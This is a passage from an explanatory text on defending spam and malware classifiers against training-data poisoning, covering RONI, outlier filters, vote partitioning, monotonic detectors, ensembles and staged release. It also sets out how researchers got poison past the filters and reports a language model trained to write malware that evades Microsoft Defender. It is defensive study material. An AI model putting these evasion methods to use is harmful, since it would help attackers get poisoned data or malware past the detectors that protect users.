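Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI, is the defence that Nelson and colleagues built against their own attacks on SpamBayes. It estimates how much harm a message would do if the filter learned from it:

1. Pick 20 messages at random from the existing training mail, and another 50 for testing.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages, and a second on the same 20 plus the new message.
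3. Count how many more test messages the second filter gets wrong.
4. Repeat this with five random samples and take the average.
5. Leave the new message out of training if the average damage is too high.

The damage is visible because the training set is so small that one message makes up about 5% of it. One message among 10,000 would barely change a filter.

Nelson and colleagues tested RONI on 120 ordinary spam messages and on seven versions of the dictionary attack, repeating each version 15 times. About 25 of the 50 test messages were good mail. On average, every attack message made the filter misjudge at least 6.8 more good messages, while no ordinary spam message made it misjudge more than 4.4. A limit between those two numbers caught every attack message and rejected no ordinary spam.

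RONI fails against the focused attack because it measures damage only on old mail. Training on spam that names a rival company and its products barely changes how the filter classifies last month's messages, and the attack's target, the rival's bid, hasn't arrived yet. A backdoor would probably also get past RONI, because none of the test items carries the trigger.

RONI also needs up to ten small training runs for every message. These runs take little compute for SpamBayes, which only counts words, but a lot for a neural network that learns from millions of files.

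### Removing unusual examples

A cheaper check drops training examples that look out of place. The simplest version computes the average μ of each class and removes any example *x* that lies too far from the average of its own class:

‖*x* − μ‖ > τ

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested this filter and four others. One measured distance only along the line between the two class averages. The other three scored examples by how badly a first model fitted them, how much they varied in directions where most data do not, or how far they were from their nearest neighbours. Each filter removed the most unusual 5% of each class, and none of the older poisoning attacks tested got past them.

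The researchers then designed attacks to get past the filters. Adding 3% poison raised the error rate of a spam filter trained on the Enron mail from 3% to 24%, and that of a film review classifier from 12% to 29%. To beat the nearest-neighbour filter, they placed many poisoned examples together so that they were one another's neighbours. A class average is harder to shift with 3% of the data, so against the filters based on averages they searched for poison only among examples that the filter would accept.

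Their fastest method was to choose a bad spam filter, one that fitted the clean mail fairly well but made many mistakes on the test mail, and then calculate which poison would lead training to that filter. It reached an error rate of 17% in 27 seconds, compared with 286 minutes for a method that improved the poison step by step.

Koh and colleagues gave the attacker the clean training data, the test data and the training method, and attacked only linear models, so their figures describe a near-worst case. But the Bi-Iocane attack needed no such knowledge, and the filters that Yang and colleagues tried did little to stop it either.

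The owner also loses data. A filter that drops the most unusual 5% of files does so even when nobody has attacked, and after concept drift those files are often the new malware that the detector most needs to learn.

### Limiting what one source can contribute

A filter that checks only content can't detect that 500 examples came from one person. Bursztein recommends capping the number of training examples that any user can contribute, or reducing the weight of a user's reports as their number grows. Suppose a spam filter counts at most ten reports per account. An attacker who wants 10,000 false reports to count then needs 1,000 accounts. Criminals sell accounts in bulk, so the cap makes the attack more expensive without preventing it. The cap also wastes good information, because a careful user who reports 200 spam messages has no more influence than one who reports ten.

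A builder can group files that are near-copies and limit each group's weight, as Yang and colleagues suggest. If each group counted as one file, 100 poisoned copies of a program would count as one. To get around this, the attacker would have to make the copies less alike, which might make them less effective. But the detector would learn less from successive versions of real programs.

Microsoft has used extra information to remove fake data from training. *Protecting the Protector* (Parikh, Stewart and Treit, 2018) describes attackers who generated artificial traffic to give a digital certificate a good reputation quickly. Microsoft's researchers first noticed an unusual amount of traffic that their models could not classify. The attackers had guessed the main features those models used, so the researchers trained additional models on other features and combined the models to filter out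 the fake traffic.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Some poison will get past any check, so an owner can also try to limit its effect. ANTIDOTE did this for network traffic by using medians. Nelson and colleagues tried a simpler method on SpamBayes, resetting its thresholds after each retraining. A dictionary attack raises the scores of spam as well as good mail, so they hoped a higher threshold would still separate the two. Good mail no longer went to the spam folder, but with 1% poison, nearly all the spam was marked "unsure", and users would have had to sort it by hand.

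*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) presents a defence with a mathematical guarantee. The owner splits the training data into *k* parts, trains a separate model on each, and accepts the majority vote. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part using only that example's content, so adding one example never moves another. One poisoned example therefore reaches only one model and can change at most one vote.

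If *n*₁ models vote for the winning verdict and *n*₂ for the other, the verdict is safe as long as the attacker has added or removed no more than

(*n*₁ − *n*₂) / 2 examples.

If 250 models vote 150 to 100, adding or removing up to 25 training examples cannot change the verdict. The limit is 24 if ties go to the other verdict. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes one example and adds another, which may fall in a different part of the training data.

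Twenty-five examples are only 0.025% of a training set of 100,000. At Bi-Iocane's poisoning rate of 0.06% per target, the same set would contain 60 poisoned examples, and the verdict would be safe only if the vote were at least 185 to 65. Using more models raises the maximum, *k*/2, but leaves each model with less training data. The table shows the effect on two image collections. "Tolerated" means the number of added or removed images that could not change a correct verdict for at least half of the test images.

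| Collection | Models | Training images per model | Accuracy of the vote | Tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1,200 | 50 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 50 | 1,000 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 44.5% | None |

Voting works well for digits because a model can learn them from a few examples. On CIFAR-10, Gao and colleagues' ordinary network reached 94% accuracy, so protecting against nine poisoned images out of 50,000 lowers accuracy by roughly 24 percentage points, though the two networks had different designs.

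Malware may be a hard case too, because if a training set contains 100 files from one family, at least 150 of 250 models will be trained without any of them.

Yang and colleagues tested this defence, and it reduced Bi-Iocane's average success only from 92% to 86%. But they used five models, which can guarantee a verdict against at most two poisoned files, and the attacker had 100 for each target, so the result is weak evidence about votes with more models. Guaranteeing a verdict against 100 poisoned files would take at least 200 models, all in agreement.

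The guarantee is much stronger when the attacker can change only labels. Every model can then learn from all the images without their labels, and the owner splits only the labels among the models. With 250 models, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.3%, and half of the test images were safe against 124 changed labels. This stronger guarantee doesn't cover label spoofing, because the attacker also adds new files.

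There may be little room to improve on voting. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on how much poison any training method can tolerate. If the conjecture is right, voting comes within a constant factor of that limit, provided that the individual models learn as much as possible from few examples.

### Counting only signs of harm

Cleaning the training data doesn't stop an attacker from disguising malware later. A monotonic classifier blocks one common disguise, which is to add harmless content. When a file gains a feature, the classifier's score can rise or stay the same but never fall:

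if *x* ≤ *x*′ in every feature, then *f*(*x*) ≤ *f*(*x*′).

In a detector that adds up weighted features, this means no weight may be negative. Malware that scores +4 will score at least +4 whatever the attacker adds to it. A backdoor whose trigger consists of added features should also fail, because training can't give the trigger a negative weight. Poisoning could still reduce the weight of the real signs of harm.

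The guarantee holds only for features that attackers can't easily remove. In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) checked 13 groups of features against this condition and kept all or part of eight. They kept imported library functions because malware can easily add an import but can't easily remove one it needs. They dropped network addresses because an attacker can change them at will.

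Incer and colleagues tested their classifier on Windows programs scanned between 2011 and 2014. It caught 61.9% of malware at a false positive rate of about 1%. An ordinary classifier using all the features caught 74.6%. They call this difference the cost of security, and it is an example of the accuracy-robustness tradeoff. They recovered most of the lost detection by running both classifiers and flagging a file if either did. Together, the two caught 73% of malware, and 56% of all malware would have been detected no matter how much content an attacker added.

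Microsoft adopted the idea in late 2018 and runs monotonic models alongside ordinary ones. The monotonic models catch less malware overall, but Microsoft says one of them protects an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that nothing else stops. Microsoft also expects monotonic models to resist the trick used against CylancePROTECT.

Microsoft's experience also shows that assumptions about features can be wrong. Incer and colleagues treated the lack of a trusted company's digital signature as suspicious, reasoning that malware authors could hardly get one. Microsoft names several malware families that carried trusted certificates, often because the attackers had impersonated real businesses. Its monotonic models ignore certificates.

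The loss of accuracy may be shrinking. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) presents MalSets, a monotonic detector for Android apps. Most detectors add up the evidence from all of an app's features, so enough harmless features can outweigh the malicious ones. MalSets turns each feature into a list of numbers and keeps only the largest number in each position. Another feature can raise these maximums but can't lower them, and none of them has a negative weight in the final score, so adding harmless features can't lower the score. The detector can also use features that first appear after training, because a language model converts their names into numbers. This matters because 85% of the distinct features in the test period had not occurred in the training year.

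Herzog and colleagues trained MalSets on apps from 2021 and tested it on apps from the following 30 months, retraining it monthly. Five kinds of attacker, including one that knew everything about the detector, could add up to 100 fragments of harmless code to each malicious app. None of them made a detected app evade MalSets. Herzog and colleagues report that MalSets also matched the best ordinary detectors when there were no attacks. When altered malware entered the monthly retraining, MalSets had the highest F1 score of the detectors compared.

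An attacker can still try to remove or conceal the malicious features, which this test did not cover. A monotonic detector also can't recognise malware that differs from harmless apps only by lacking features they have. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proves that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotonic one with suitably processed features. If so, developers lose nothing in principle by making a detector monotonic, and the hard part is finding the right features.

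Monotonic classifiers don't protect against false positives. If an attacker plants a sign of harm in someone else's file, its harmless content can't lower the score.

### Combining detectors that fail differently

A company can also combine several models, since any one of them will sometimes fail. Parikh and colleagues describe a set of Microsoft models that differ in their features, learning methods, training data and settings, and another model that learns how to combine their scores. In one small attack in Canada, three of the models scored a malicious file between 0.06 and 0.08, suggesting it was clean. A model that used features chosen by researchers scored it 0.99, and the combined score was 0.91, high enough for the file to count as malware.

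In a test, the combination withstood an attack that compromised one of its models. Adding ten models that gave random answers lowered the detection rate only from 96.18% to 95.85% and raised the false positive rate from 0.87% to 0.91%. However, the combination can learn to ignore random answers more easily than those of a model that is usually right and fails only on the attacker's files.

The rule for combining detectors' verdicts determines which attacks the system can withstand. Suppose three detectors each miss 10% of malware and flag 1% of harmless files, and their errors are independent.

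| State of the detectors | Flag if any one does: missed malware / false positives | Flag if two do: missed malware / false positives |
|---|---|---|
| All three work | 0.1% / 3% | 2.8% / 0.03% |
| One passes everything | 1% / 2% | 19% / 0.01% |
| One flags everything | 0% / 100% | 1% / 2% |

The first rule copes well with an integrity attack on one detector, but an availability attack on one detector makes the whole system useless. The second rule limits the damage from an availability attack but lets more malware through in an integrity attack. An owner can combine the two, for example by sending a file to an analyst if one detector flags it and blocking it automatically only if two do, but this takes up analysts' time. Neither rule helps much if all three detectors were trained on the same spoofed labels.

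A sandbox adds a different kind of evidence by recording what a file does when it runs. Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) describes how the company combines sandbox checks with several tiers of models. During the Bad Rabbit ransomware outbreak of October 2017, Microsoft had protection in place after 14 minutes. That is fast, but a sandbox always takes time, and its owner must meanwhile either hold the file back or let the first victims run it. Some malware also checks for analysis tools, as the group behind GuardBreaker did, and can behave harmlessly when it finds them.

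Models that run on the security company's servers can react sooner. In February 2018, a campaign to spread the Emotet malware reached more than a thousand potential victims within 30 minutes. Microsoft's *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018) reports that a combination of models on customers' computers and on the company's servers protected them all. Attackers also can't test against the server models in private. However, a computer without a connection has only the weaker local models.

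These success stories come from the vendor itself. In a more independent test in 2025, a researcher trained an open language model to write malware that evades Microsoft's product for companies. Tom's Hardware's *AI malware can now evade Microsoft Defender* reports that about 8% of the model's attempts bypassed the product completely, compared with less than 1% for general-purpose models. Stopping about 92% of purpose-built malware is useful, but if attempts were independent, an attacker would have a better than even chance of at least one complete bypass in nine attempts.

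### Checking a new version before everyone gets it

Owners can also test for poisoning after training. Bursztein recommends keeping a fixed collection of known attacks and normal items that every new version of the detector must classify correctly before release. People choose these items by hand, so attackers can't add to them by sending mail or reporting spam.

Such a test should catch a dictionary attack, which damages ordinary mail. It will miss a backdoor unless the collection contains the trigger. It can catch targeted false positives if the owner thinks of the targets in advance. For example, a test that included TikTok would have exposed Lan and colleagues' attack on that app. A small developer's program is harder to protect this way because the owner may not think to include it.

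The collection has to stay independent of the training data. Parikh and colleagues found that some of their features revealed the labels, which inflated their results. When they removed those features, the measured detection rate fell from 92% to 82%. Because of concept drift, somebody also has to keep updating the collection and checking every addition.

A staged release can reveal problems that no prepared test covers. The owner can run the new version silently on live traffic, compare its verdicts with those of the old one, and have people examine the differences. The owner can then let it act on a small share of the traffic. If Microsoft had released its mistaken printer detection of 2013 to 1% of customers first, the error would have affected thousands of them instead of hundreds of thousands. However, most customers lack protection against the newest malware during testing.

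If something still goes wrong, the owner can return to an earlier version of the detector. This requires keeping old models and training data, and being able to stop automatic actions while people investigate. The earlier version will miss some recent malware, and it helps only if it predates the poisoning. An owner who compares only consecutive versions may never notice a boiling frog attack. Also comparing each new version with one from a year ago would make slow changes easier to see, but people would then have to separate the attacker's influence from a year of ordinary drift.
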